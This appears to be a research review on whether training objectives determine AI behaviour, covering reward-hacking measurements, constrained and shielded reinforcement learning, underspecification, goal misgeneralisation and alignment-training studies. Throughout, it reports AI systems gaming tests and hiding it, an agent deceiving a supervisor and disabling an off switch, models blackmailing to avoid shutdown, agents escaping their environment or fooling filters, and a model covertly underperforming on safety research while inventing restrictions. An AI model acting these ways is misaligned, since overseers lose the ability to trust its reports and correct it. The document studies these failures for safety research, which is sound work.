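| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
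| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the hard tasks, although increases as small as Claude Opus 4.5's could be due to chance. An honest solution typically took 23 steps on a hard task and 12 on a standard one, which suggests that models take shortcuts more often when honest work takes longer.

Tests of models from 2026 have found higher rates of cheating on some tasks. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the task in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. Cursor used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at real software problems, and judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't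 reliably admit this when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate for GPT-5.4 on cybersecurity tasks was 14.1 per cent.

These figures can't be combined into a single rate, because the tests define cheating differently and often use tasks chosen for their difficulty. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, shows how much the definition can matter. Gui gave models 20 hard programming problems on a computer with no internet access and no copy of the solution. Nearly every model still searched for a copy, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. But Gui's most severe category includes listing the computer's installed software, and an honest programmer might well do that for one of the problems, which was to fix a program that failed to connect to a software library.

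*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking without judging what a model was trying to do. It gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests for individual features, then ran hidden tests that required those features to work together. It defines reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. Instead of a working compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the tests.

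That table is an obvious hack, but a programmer who builds each feature in good faith and combines them badly would also have a large gap. Such mistakes may explain why weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, while some other tests found more hacking in stronger ones.

Hacking can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, as the evaluators intended, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, as the written scoring rule allowed.

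### What designers can fix by changing the objective

Closing the gap between the written objective and the intended one may take more than asking for honest work, which has had little effect in some tests. Rogero reproduces results that METR published in 2025, in which models hacked in 80 per cent of attempts with the original instructions. The rate was still 80 per cent when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when it asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. Such a request adds to the written instructions without changing how the task is scored.

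Changing the scoring and the surroundings worked much better in Thaman's test. When Thaman removed files that gave away answers, protected the checking programs and verified each step, the hacking rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the task success rate hardly changed. This supports part of the specification claim, since the same models behaved much better under a better specification. Such changes are harder to make for work that no program can check, and Thaman expects better models to find subtler exploits.

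The objective of a task doesn't determine how a model behaves on it. The models Thaman tested all faced the same tasks and checks, yet their rates on the standard versions ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training data, but V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero's relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The objectives of that later training also differed, so a defender of the specification claim could say that they explain the gap. To test that reply, researchers would have to hold the training objective fixed and vary the algorithm or the data.

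## What constraints on actions add

A specification includes limits on what the agent may do as well as an objective. To prevent an action, a designer can either forbid it or penalise it. An agent that loses 10 points for running a red light will still run it whenever it expects to gain more than 10 by doing so, whereas forbidding the action rules it out however large the gain. Forbidding it also protects people while the agent is still learning, since an agent usually has to be penalised many times before it learns to avoid an action.

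### A limit compared with a price

In a constrained decision problem, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ b,

where R(π) is the policy's expected return, C(π) is its expected cost, and b is the limit. The penalised version drops the limit and maximises R(π) − λC(π), where λ is the price of one unit of cost.

Suppose a delivery drone has two routes. The fast route allows 10 deliveries a day but makes 4 hours of noise over a town, and the quiet route allows 6 deliveries and makes no noise. The town permits an average of 2 hours of noise a day. The best policy within the limit is to use each route half the time, which averages 8 deliveries and 2 hours of noise a day.

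No fixed penalty reliably leads to this policy. At a penalty of half a delivery per hour of noise, the fast route scores 8 and the quiet one 6, so the drone takes the fast route every day and breaks the limit. At a penalty of 2, the fast route scores 2, so the drone always takes the quiet route and makes two fewer deliveries a day than the limit allows. At a penalty of exactly 1, both routes and every mixture of them score 6, so the score does not favour the mixture that meets the limit.

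If the drone had to choose one route permanently, any penalty above 1 would lead to the same choice as the limit. But to set that penalty, the designer would have to know both routes' results, which the drone may not have discovered yet. If the fast route turned out to allow 16 deliveries, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5, whereas the limit would stay at 2 hours.

The two versions have the same best achievable score. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) gives the usual condition for this, that some policy stays strictly within the limit. There is then a penalty weight λ at which the best value of R(π) − λ(C(π) − b) equals the best return possible under the limit. For the drone, λ is 1 and the best value is 6 + 2 = 8. This equality can fail when the agent must plan for the worst of several possible environments.

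Even when the penalised and constrained versions have the same best score, they may not lead to the same policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the penalised version leads to the right policy only if no other policy ties with it at the right penalty weights. They expect ties to be common. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms, and as much of the rest as possible in the space between them. Depending on the penalty weights, the robot stays in one room forever, spends too little time in the rooms, or gets the same score whatever it does.

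They keep changing the penalties while the robot works. The penalty for neglecting a room rises when the robot has fallen behind on its visits and falls when it is ahead, so the robot keeps switching policies. Over a long run it meets the limits on average, even though none of the policies it uses would meet them alone. An older method, in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), raises the penalty until the agent satisfies the limit. This removes the guesswork in setting the penalty, but it could leave the drone on the quiet route every day.

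### Masking actions

A limit on an average still allows occasional very bad outcomes. A designer can rule out an action altogether by masking it, which means setting its probability to zero before the agent chooses. If an agent gives four actions a probability of 1/4 each and the designer masks one, the probabilities of the other three rise to 1/3 each.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared masking invalid actions with penalising them in a simple strategy game. The agent earned points by telling a worker to collect resources. To command a unit, it had to select the square containing that unit. On the largest map, usually only 2 of the 576 squares contained a unit it could command. The table shows the average return on each map. The penalty column gives the best result from four sizes of penalty, including zero.

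| Map size | Penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

The largest penalty failed even on the smallest map, where the agent stopped choosing invalid units but also collected nothing.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues explain why learning without a mask can go so badly in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026). Each failed attempt at an action makes the agent less likely to try it again. Because the network uses the same weights in every state, the agent also becomes less likely to try the action in states where it would work. In the game Craftax, an agent can go downstairs only when standing on a staircase. Without a mask, the probability that an agent on a staircase would go down fell from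 about 2.3 per cent to below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames, before the agent had learned what stairs were for.

The unmasked agent eventually recovered. With the largest network, its final return was 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the masked agent. But removing the mask after training reduced the masked agent's return to −0.9. It had never needed to learn which actions were valid. Also training the network to predict which actions were valid raised the return without the mask to 43.2.

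A mask therefore guarantees that the agent won't take a masked action, whatever it has learned, but only while the mask is in place. Someone must also be able to work out which actions to mask in each state. The guarantee does not cover the consequences of the actions that remain.

### Shields

Some actions do no immediate harm but make later harm unavoidable, such as driving towards a cliff until it is too late to brake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to deal with this using a shield, a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces unsafe ones. Designers supply a safety rule in formal logic and a rough model of what the environment can do. A computer then finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead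 to another such state.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, during which there might be no outflow. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow could raise the level from 94 litres to 100.

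The agent can then learn to save energy in any way that keeps to the rule, and it won't break the rule as long as the model covers everything the real tank can do. If a fault raised the inflow to 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. In a driving simulation, a shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

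A shield of this kind blocks any action with even a tiny chance of harm, which may leave the agent with few available actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study shields that allow harm up to a set probability. They prove that, in some environments, no such shield can both enforce the limit and permit every safe policy.

For example, suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and an action that always breaks something, and the permitted chance of breakage is 50 per cent. The robot meets this limit if its policy is to take the destructive action in only one of the rooms, whichever it is. To avoid interfering with either of those two policies, the shield must allow the destructive action in both rooms. But it then also allows a policy that takes the action in both, which breaks something every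 time.

Heck and colleagues also construct shields that enforce the limit and allow more actions as they collect data. In one small grid world with a 20 per cent limit on risk, a classical shield allowed a reward-seeking agent 2 per cent of its choices, while one of the new shields allowed 94 per cent and kept the risk at 12.5 per cent. On some other tasks the gain was negligible. The method requires a completely known model, and the largest one they tested had about 87,000 states.

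Robots that move continuously have infinitely many possible states, so researchers usually measure a problem's difficulty by the number of dimensions, or values needed to describe a state. A robot with five joints, each with an angle and a speed, has ten dimensions. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports safety guarantees for robotic tasks with up to ten dimensions, where earlier methods struggle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns its model of the environment from data, but the calculations can become demanding above about 20 dimensions. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) computes shields for parts of a problem and combines them.

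These numbers are much smaller than the thousands of pixels in a small picture, but a shield's model only has to cover what matters for safety. Alshiekh and colleagues built a shield for an agent that played a submarine game using screen images. The shield's model covered little more than depth, oxygen and the number of divers on board.

Shields for language-model agents can check records instead of predicting the physical world. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), formally verified rules check each action an agent proposes, such as a change to a customer's order, against a database and a log of earlier events. Text the agent has read does not count as evidence, so a message claiming that the customer agreed can't authorize the action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) explains that such guarantees depend on fixed tests of whether an action is acceptable, or on explicit statistical assumptions, and do not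 amount to "universal semantic safety". For example, a rule against sending confidential files is only as reliable as the test for whether a file is confidential.

### Policies that must pass a safety test

Another method needs no model of how the environment works. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed it in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) and published a version in *Science* in 2019. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user defines unsafe behaviour and chooses δ, the acceptable chance of approving an unsafe policy. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes, a typical algorithm then:

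1. splits the data into two parts;
2. uses one part to choose a candidate policy;
3. uses the other part to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's unsafe behaviour that holds with probability at least 1 − δ;
4. returns the candidate if this limit is acceptable, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the user allows harm in at most 5 per cent of cases and sets δ to 0.05. If a candidate's true rate of harm is above 5 per cent, the chance that it causes no harm in 59 independent test cases is below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. So 59 harmless cases are enough to approve a candidate. The calculation is the same for a small table of numbers and a huge neural network, which is why the method can extend to training language models from human feedback.

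Guarantees against rare harms are difficult to obtain because the user needs about 30,000 test cases without any harm to show that harm occurs in fewer than one case in 10,000. The guarantee also assumes that the test cases resemble those the policy will meet in use. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policies it produces but can't regulate one that somebody else has already trained. Most companies that use a commercial model are using one that somebody else trained.

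### The same override with four algorithms

A mask or shield changes what an agent does, but its effect on what the agent learns depends on the learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares different algorithms under the same reward and override.

In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for honest work is 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw adds 1 in either case. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

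The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy from it every time. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the experiment.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
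| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will take the best available action afterwards. When the supervisor replaces "exploit" with "abort", the algorithm attributes the loss of 3 to "abort", so "exploit" still looks best and the agent keeps choosing it and getting caught. Langlois and Everitt prove that, if Q-learning keeps trying every action in every state, it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

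Sarsa instead values an action by what the agent's current policy does next. The virtual version uses the action the policy would have chosen, so the override again has no effect. The empirical version uses the action that actually took place, so it learns that entering reality leads to an abort and stays in the simulation. An evolution strategy tries out whole policies and favours those with more total reward. It found the policy that behaves well when the supervisor is checking and exploits the flaw in reality.

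All four algorithms had the same reward and the same override, so the specification can't explain why they behaved differently. Only the evolution strategy got close to the best possible score, so the other three fail premise P2, as a defender of the specification claim could point out. But the evolution strategy got that score by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable here, because their repeated attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious.

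Ignoring overrides is not always better. In another experiment, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms disabled it. In a third, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions would be random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. These environments were tiny, but they show that a reward and a constraint do not always determine what an agent learns.

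### Harms that nobody described

Constraints can make the designer's task easier, because the reward then only has to favour the right behaviour among the actions that remain. But they cover only the actions and harms that their author could describe. The water-tank shield has no rule about temperature, so it would allow a controller to save energy by letting the water go cold. Similarly, a rule against deleting files does not stop an agent from overwriting them with blank ones.

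A designer can instead train a filter to recognise harmful actions from examples, but the agent may learn to get past it. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled such a filter. Even a boundary that is easy to describe can fail. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left the environment intended for them.

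## Why the same objective can yield different behaviour

An objective ranks policies by the scores they get in training. If two policies act alike in every training situation, they get the same score under any reward, even if they would act differently elsewhere, so a designer can't rule out just one of them by changing the reward alone. Premise P3 of the specification claim, that any policy that scores close to the best in training also behaves correctly in use, can therefore fail. Premise P2, that the learner gets close to the best score, can fail too. One way to test both premises is to keep the objective fixed and change something else, such as the algorithm, its random starting point, the training situations or the wording of the data.

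### Cliff walking

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which two algorithms learn different routes from the same reward. An agent has to cross a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move, or 100 if it steps into the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top row takes 17.

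During training, the agent makes a random move one time in ten and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. Both algorithms store an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Each time action a leads to a reward r and a new state s′, they move Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent takes next

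Suppose the agent steps right along the edge and lands on a square eight moves from the goal. Its estimates there are −8 for going right, −10 for going up or left, and −113 for going down, since a fall brings a penalty of 100 and leaves 13 moves to the goal. Q-learning's target is −1 − 8 = −9, because it uses the estimate for the best next action. Sarsa's target is also −9 if the agent goes right, but 2.5 per cent of the time a random move takes the agent over the edge and the target is −114. Across all four directions, Sarsa's targets average about −11.7. Similar losses on the other edge squares add up, so under Sarsa the longer route gets the better estimate.

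Q-learning therefore learns the edge route, while Sarsa learns a safer one. The edge route is better for an agent that never makes a random move, but Q-learning receives less reward during training because its agent keeps falling off the cliff. With a 2.5 per cent chance of a fall on each of ten squares, about 22 per cent of its attempts to cross end in a fall.

The difference fades as the agent explores less. If it makes a random move with probability ε, it loses roughly 250ε points per crossing to falls from the edge. That is 25 points when ε is 0.1 but only 0.25 when ε is 0.001, which is less than it would lose by making the two extra moves needed to cross one row higher. If ε gradually decreases to zero, both algorithms learn the edge route.

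A defender of the specification claim can fairly say that P2 eventually holds for both algorithms, and that the designer never specified whether falls during training matter. But many robots would have to learn while doing their jobs, so the choice of algorithm would determine how often they fall. Such differences also don't always fade. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments with overridden actions, Q-learning and Sarsa handled overrides differently, and less exploration would not have removed that difference.

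### Equal test scores

The same algorithm trained on the same dataset can produce predictors that behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data and arbitrary details determine which one it returns. One such detail is the random seed, a number that sets a network's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

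They illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic, fitted to its first few weeks. The early data show how fast the number of cases is growing, which depends on the rate of infection minus the rate of recovery. Suppose each infected person infects 0.4 others a day and has a 20 per cent chance of recovering each day. Another possibility is 0.25 infections a day and a 5 per cent chance of recovery. Cases grow equally fast at first. But each person infects 2 others in total in the first version and 5 in the second, and if R is that number, the share of the population infected at the peak is

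1 − (1 + ln R) / R.

This is 15 per cent in the first version and 48 per cent in the second. A program that fits the early data could return either, depending on the starting values of its search.

Neural networks have millions of such loosely determined numbers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on pictures with changes such as pixelation. Copies of a network that detects eye disease also gave similar results on pictures from camera types in the training data, but their results varied more on pictures from a new camera type.

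Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen found an even larger effect in 2019. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, a hundred times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They then tested pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

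All hundred copies satisfied P2 about equally well, so these results count against P3. The copies had the same objective, algorithm and data, so the differences between them came from luck. Designers can reduce the role of luck by training many copies and keeping one that passes extra tests. If one copy in ten handles swapped sentences well, training 30 copies gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. But they have to think of the test first, which amounts to adding a requirement to the specification after discovering it was missing.

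### Goal misgeneralisation

Different random seeds make copies of a system behave differently, but sometimes nearly every copy learns the same wrong thing. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system trained on a correct objective competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who used a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10, for reaching a coin.

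In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often missed the coin and carried on to the end, because it had learned to go there instead of to the coin.

The reward was correctly specified, but "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same actions on every training level, so both goals earned the full 10 points. Doubling the reward for the coin would have doubled it for both. The agent's inductive bias led it to learn the second goal, perhaps because a network can learn to keep moving right without learning to recognise a coin.

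Changing the training levels did help. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels, and the more levels they did this in, the less often the agents ignored the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment and got the same result. They then placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level, even where it had never seen one.

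The varied levels worked because running right and going for the coin now earned different rewards. Suppose the coin is away from the wall on 2 per cent of levels, and an agent that simply runs right misses half of those coins. It earns 0.1 points less per level on average than an agent that goes for the coin. That difference is small, but training can act on it, whereas before the two agents would have earned the same reward.

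Another remedy leaves the rewarded levels unchanged. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that trained on the usual levels, then kept learning without reward on levels with the coin in a different place. It learned to go for the coin. But the earlier rewards fit both goals equally well, so ACE's preference for the coin must have come from its method or its designers' choices. A good score on the new levels is also weak evidence that an agent has the right goal. *CoinRun* notes that an ordinary agent's small advantage of 3.63 per cent there could have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

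Shah and colleagues found the same failure in systems very different from a platform game. In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, despite repeated penalties. In another experiment, they gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown quantities before working out a sum. When a sum had no unknowns, Gopher sometimes asked an unnecessary question anyway, such as what 6 was.

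These experiments used small environments or models that are old by current standards. They establish that a correct reward does not guarantee that a model learns the right goal, since one clear counterexample is enough to show this. They don't show how often current models learn the wrong goal, which depends on how well the training situations cover the ones that matter.

### Showing a model the reasons for an action

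In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4's safety training had a gap in coverage, because most of it consisted of ordinary conversations without the software tools that let a model send emails or take other actions for itself.

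Kutasov and colleagues tested ways to stop a model from misbehaving in three kinds of dilemma, in which it could commit blackmail, sabotage a rival's research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which an AI had behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

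They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, for example to be transparent and respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI also resisted temptation in these transcripts, but was more likely to discuss why. The best version reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

In a third dataset, users faced the dilemmas and the AI only advised them. The table gives the size of each dataset in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

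| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and discusses its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a user | 3 million | 1% |

Claude produced the advice by comparing each draft answer with part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewriting the answer to fit that part better. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent.

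The model trained on advice also did better than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test on a separate automated assessment of many kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. It was trained directly on such dilemmas and almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

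If the specification is "resist the temptation", the first two datasets satisfied it equally well, yet the results differed by a factor of five. Technically, the objective in this kind of training is to predict the transcripts, so rewriting them changes the objective. But if every training example is part of the objective, the specification claim becomes the much weaker claim that behaviour depends on the loss function and the data. A designer could then no longer check the specification by reading a short description of what the model should do.

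Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. When they trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of this text was written to resemble the test. The stories often described the character's thinking, so they too gave reasons as well as actions.

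In a further experiment, the researchers took reinforcement learning tasks in which users made harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but added descriptions of tools the model didn't need and made the background instructions more varied. Behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster during training. As in CoinRun, extra variety helped even though the new training situations were still quite unlike the test.

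Kutasov and colleagues say their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning, and they do not conclude that the objective is unimportant. They do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in tasks that encourage hacking. Most of their experiments used smaller or older Claude models. Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about Anthropic's alignment training as a whole, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December that it often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

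### Changing the instruction before an answer

Training a model to cheat in harmless ways can also make it misbehave in unrelated ways. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as writing a poem to satisfy a crude scoring rule. As expected, the model went on to cheat on other tasks. But it also sometimes fantasised about ruling as a dictator, gave users dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down, none of which appeared in the examples.

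How widely a model applies a learned behaviour can depend on the instructions in its training prompts. Daniel Tan and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a technique called inoculation prompting. They trained a model on Spanish answers written entirely in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts. When they later removed the instruction, the model used capitals but still answered in English.

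The likely explanation is that the instruction already makes Spanish probable, so the loss from Spanish is low and training does little to change the model's general habits. The instruction doesn't make the capitals probable, so training has to change the weights to produce them. Nevan Wichers and colleagues used the same idea against reward hacking. They trained models on code that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs, and changed the prompts to request such code. The models were then less likely to write it when it wasn't requested.

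Kutasov and colleagues used an instruction in the opposite way, telling the model to "stop at nothing" and then showing it examples of good behaviour. This reduced misconduct more than the same examples alone did, presumably because the model had to learn to behave well despite the instruction.

In Tan's experiment, a single sentence changed what the model did later, even though the loss function and the answers stayed the same. A designer who looked only at the answers could not have predicted the difference. The technique may also hide a problem it seems to solve. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for this kind of spreading misconduct can leave it hidden until something in the context triggers it. If a model has learned to misbehave only after certain cues, a test without those cues will miss the misbehaviour, and a user may trigger it by accident.

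### Tasks described as safety research

OpenAI found by accident that its GPT-6 Astra model was sensitive to such a cue. In August 2026, some of its researchers noticed that Astra kept inventing obstacles and abandoning working solutions when they used it for safety research. One project on sabotage by AI models was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model. Mowshowitz quotes much of OpenAI's November report in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

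To test the suspicion, OpenAI prepared pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. One version presented the work as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no difference.

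OpenAI then excluded certain attempts, using Astra's written reasoning to identify them. Each row of the table also applies the exclusions above it.

| Attempts excluded | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Reasoning that reveals a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Reasoning that expresses any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row suggests that ethical doubts were related to the gap, but it doesn't prove that they caused it. Tasks that raise doubts may also be harder, and removing those tasks could shrink the gap for that reason. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger, which is stronger evidence. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, and it found no sign that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research strategically. A cautious model could still have refused openly, which would have taken up much less of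 the researchers' time.

The problem also occurred in everyday work. Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of safety requests from OpenAI's staff and 0.11 per cent of requests for capabilities research. These figures may understate the problem, since most of the gap in the experiment came from attempts whose reasoning showed no such decision. Relatedly, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

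It remains unclear whether the objective caused this behaviour. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and one of the automatic graders used in training sometimes scored covertly reduced effort higher than either an open refusal or finished work. If those scores led Astra to behave this way, this is an ordinary case of a faulty reward and supports the view that designers should concentrate on the objective.

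Other findings suggest that the training data was a cause. Training on one dataset made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. When OpenAI subtracted the changes that this dataset had made to the weights, the gap disappeared. But further experiments did not show that the dataset could explain the behaviour by itself, and subtracting weight changes is too unlike normal training to identify the cause. The grader and the dataset might each have contributed.

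### Whether the dataset decides everything

James Betker, then an engineer at OpenAI, made an extreme case for the importance of data in a 2023 essay, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*. After training many image generators, Betker had concluded that large enough models trained for long enough on the same data end up behaving in much the same way. On this view, the architecture, settings and training method affect how efficiently a model learns but not its final behaviour.

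Theory gives good reason to expect something like this. The true probabilities give the lowest logarithmic loss, so all learners that get close to that loss must make nearly the same predictions for prompts that are very common in the data. They can still disagree about rare prompts, for the reason Li and Teng give.

The argument also assumes that the learners share an objective. Suppose five deliveries arrive 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 minutes late, and a learner must predict the delay with a single number. Predicting 2 minutes gives the smallest average squared error, and predicting 0 gives the smallest average absolute error. The two objectives lead to different predictions from the same data, so Betker's claim is false if it means that the objective makes no difference. It is more plausible as a comparison of models that all learn to imitate their data.

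A 2024 experiment by Zahra Kadkhodaie, Florentin Guth and colleagues supports this narrower claim. They trained two image generators on collections of face photographs that had no pictures in common. With few photographs, each network reproduced its own training pictures. With about 100,000 each, the two networks turned the same random noise into almost identical new faces. So with that much data, the outcome depended on the general pattern in the photographs and hardly at all on the particular examples.

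But the two networks had the same design, and the researchers attribute the networks' success to an inductive bias that suits photographs. The networks showed the same bias on some artificial images where a different one would have been better, and they did worse than the best possible method. The data could determine the outcome for faces partly because the networks were already well suited to faces.

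Networks with different designs also become alike in some respects. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared the lists of numbers that networks use to represent their inputs. For each item, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours in one network were also its nearest neighbours in another. Image networks that performed well on many tasks shared more neighbours with one another than weak ones did. Better language models also shared more neighbours with image networks, despite having trained on text rather than pictures. Huh and colleagues suggest that the networks are approaching a shared model of the world.

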